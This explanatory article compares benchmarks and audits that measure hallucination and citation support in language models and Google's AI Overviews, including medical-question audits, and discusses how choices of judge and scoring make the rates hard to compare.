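Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. The company benefits if customers think hallucination is common, so an independent check would be useful, though this interest doesn't show that the figures are wrong. The company's researchers have been open about the weaknesses of detectors. Tamber and colleagues cite those weaknesses as their reason for developing FaithJudge, which they used to build a second leaderboard covering question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

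The models in these results are now about a year old, and developers' own figures for newer ones can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A score may therefore come from a slower and more expensive setting than the one a customer uses. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the model's system card how it ran its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark.

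### Specialist questions with cited answers

HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is much harder than summarising one article. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims as it answers.

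For the first three subjects, a judge built on GPT-5 mini extracts the claims that carry a citation. It searches for the cited work, opens web pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail. In programming, where answers rarely cite anything, the judge checks the whole response for packages or functions that don't exist.

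The second verdict catches errors that a reader would miss by checking only that the cited paper exists. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but says that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Even with search, the models often attribute details to a source that doesn't contain them. Errors were more common in later turns, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

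Reasoning reduced hallucination here, although more reasoning did not always reduce it further. This seems to conflict with Vectara's results. The reason may be that a hard question gives a model something to work out and check, whereas a summary mostly requires it to stay close to the text.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The test included no legal or medical answers. The judge matched the students' agreed labels on 97.0% of claims for whether the cited work existed and 87.9% for whether it supported the claim. The students matched each other on support for 92.5% of claims. Because the judge's labels for support differed from theirs on about one claim in eight, the eight-point gap between the two leading models could shrink or grow considerably if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's claims than on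 the other's.

These rates are for difficult questions. Half of the research questions, for example, come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Answers about famous papers are probably more reliable.

### Google's AI Overviews

Audits of deployed products test the text that users see. Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results. A version of Gemini writes them from web pages and links to the pages it cites. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received an overview for 7,583 of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches.

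Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis saved the overviews and the text of the cited pages. They had Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split each overview into claims and compare every claim with all the pages the overview cited. This produced 98,020 verdicts on claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
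| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less precise terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 pm (a page gives this time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages contradict each other | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the mission only loops around it) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

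Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, and together these cover 11.0% of claims. For 4.1% of all claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with each other about it. The text the crawler could retrieve did not address the other 7.0%.

The rate of unsupported claims depends on how borderline cases are counted. The judge's instructions, for example, label as "Vague" the claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system when the page mentions only "several hardware upgrades". A strict reader would call that claim unsupported, because the upgrades might not involve the camera. If every "Vague" claim counted as unsupported, the rate would be 15.4%. If "Ambiguous" claims counted as supported, because at least one page may support them, it would be 9.6%.

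The pages supported every claim in only 41.9% of the overviews. The median overview had 93.3% of its claims supported, and 64 overviews had none supported. An overview contains about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims occurred independently at the same rate, about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have none. The observed 41.9% is higher, which suggests that unsupported claims cluster in some overviews, though short overviews also raise the figure because they contain fewer claims that could be unsupported.

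Two annotators checked both the claim extraction and the verdicts. In 100 overviews, they found fault with only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims, but the model had missed 273 other facts, so about one fact in six went unchecked. They also relabelled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with the judge on 98. The judge was too generous in the other two cases, one on a "Clear" claim and one on a "Vague" claim.

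That result is reassuring about the claims the judge rejected but is weaker evidence about those it accepted, because only 20 of almost 83,000 "Clear" verdicts were checked. One mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from near zero to about 25%. If 5% of the "Clear" claims lacked support, the overall rate would rise by about four points.

Other problems inflate the rate. The crawler did not read pages on social media or video sites, so a claim based on a YouTube video would look unsupported. Overviews that cited at least one such site contained 5,658 claims labelled "Incorrect" or "Omitted". If the unread pages supported all those claims, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

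Pages that change quickly caused more false alarms. The judge found support for only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, which includes searches such as "weather today". By the time the crawler reached a forecast page, hours or days later, the temperature on it had often changed. Searches about school closures had the same problem. After the researchers excluded such searches from the other categories, support in those categories ranged from 85.9% to 94.8%, with health the highest.

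Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, using existing ratings of web domains. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Credibility was largely independent of whether the pages supported the claims. This makes sense because support depends on how accurately the model restates the page, whereas the credibility score only rates the publisher. A model can misread a Reuters report as easily as a hobbyist's blog post, so choosing better sources would not be enough to remove unsupported claims.

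The sample consists of trending searches, and about half concern sport, so it may not represent the rarer questions people ask Google. When the same search produced an overview on successive dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the cited pages usually differed too.

### AI Overviews on medical questions

A second audit of the same product found much worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google from 16 to 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

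The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, which gave 24,060 statements in 3,474 overviews. They could score only about half.

| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, but no cited page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, but with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
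| Undecided, because the researchers could not read a cited page | 2,618 | 10.9% |

The first two rows cover the 12,175 statements that the researchers could score, and the cited pages supported 47.1% of them. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

The judge was HallOumi, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters, and it was stricter than the human coders. On a sample of 100 statements, the coders found 67 supported and HallOumi found 54. It rejected 16 that the coders had accepted and accepted 3 that they had rejected. The standard correction for a judge's errors raises the estimated share of supported statements in the whole audit from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the error rates rest on only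 100 statements. The two coders also labelled different parts of the sample, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

Even the corrected figure excludes factual statements with no citation. If those count as failures, as in citation recall, cited pages supported only about 40% of the statements that needed support, excluding undecided statements.

The two audits differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

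| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March to April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Searches | Trending topics | Health questions, typically 31 words long |
| Unit | Single claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that may support it | Any page the overview cites | Only pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

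Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the gap is partly due to the earlier audit's simpler questions and different judge. But question length and complexity had little effect in their own data. On 1,714 shorter questions without follow-ups, cited pages supported 49.9% of statements, less than three points more than in the full set. The focus on health doesn't explain the gap either, because health had the highest support of any category in the earlier audit, though that category included only 74 overviews.

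The rule about which pages count probably matters more. Suppose an overview cites page 1 after its first paragraph and page 2 after its second, but the evidence for the first paragraph is on page 2. The earlier audit would accept the first paragraph, since that audit tests whether the overview as a whole rests on its sources. The medical audit tests whether a reader who follows a link will find the evidence there, so it would reject the paragraph.

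Scoring larger units of text can lower the measured error rate. In the medical audit, a paragraph passes if the cited pages support at least half of its factual sentences, so it can pass with an error that a claim-by-claim check would count.

According to Agnoli and colleagues, an evaluation of AI Overviews that the *New York Times* published in April 2026 also used HallOumi and found 67% of statements supported, again less than Grok did. Both research teams have released their data, so someone could run a single judge over both sets and measure how much of the gap comes from using different judges.

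The medical audit also used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against the doctors' marking schemes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had described a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statement to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one.

Overviews with better support did not score higher for accuracy or completeness (the correlation was 0.01), and those that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. A reader therefore could not use the quality of an overview's citations to judge whether its medical advice was sound. Gemini may have written many of the answers largely from what it learned in training and added citations afterwards, but the audit can't confirm this. The cited pages may also have been incomplete or out of date.

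### Why the rates don't form a ranking

Ranking all these percentages in one list would be misleading. In the spring audit, 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews were unsupported, and 58.1% of whole responses contained an unsupported claim. Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard is a share of whole summaries, so the 58.1% is the more comparable figure. Even that comparison is unfair, because Gemini was given an article to summarise while AI Overviews had to find its own pages, and different judges checked the results.

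Models in the same family can also have very different rates. The table includes LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers on well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% on it without searching the web.

| Test | Model | What counts | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family, no search | Claims in long answers from memory | About 1% |
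| Summaries labelled by Ding and colleagues | GPT-5 | Sentences | 6%, or 22% with doubtful cases |
| Vectara's leaderboard | GPT-5 | Whole summaries | Over 10% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Mostly claims with citations | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest rate in the table, even though it is newer than GPT-5 and could search the web. This is probably because HalluHard's questions cover obscure material and its grading checks details against the cited work. Judges also contribute to the differences between rates. On FACTS Grounding, for example, their errors would limit even a perfectly faithful model to a score of about 78%.

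Comparisons are more reliable within a single test, where the same judge scores every model on the same documents. Even then, the difference between reasoning models and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may partly reflect how HHEM treats inferences.

Benchmarks that test answers from memory should be listed separately, because they give the model no source to depart from. AA-Omniscience, for example, uses factual questions without documents to test what a model has learned and whether it abstains when it hasn't learned the answer.
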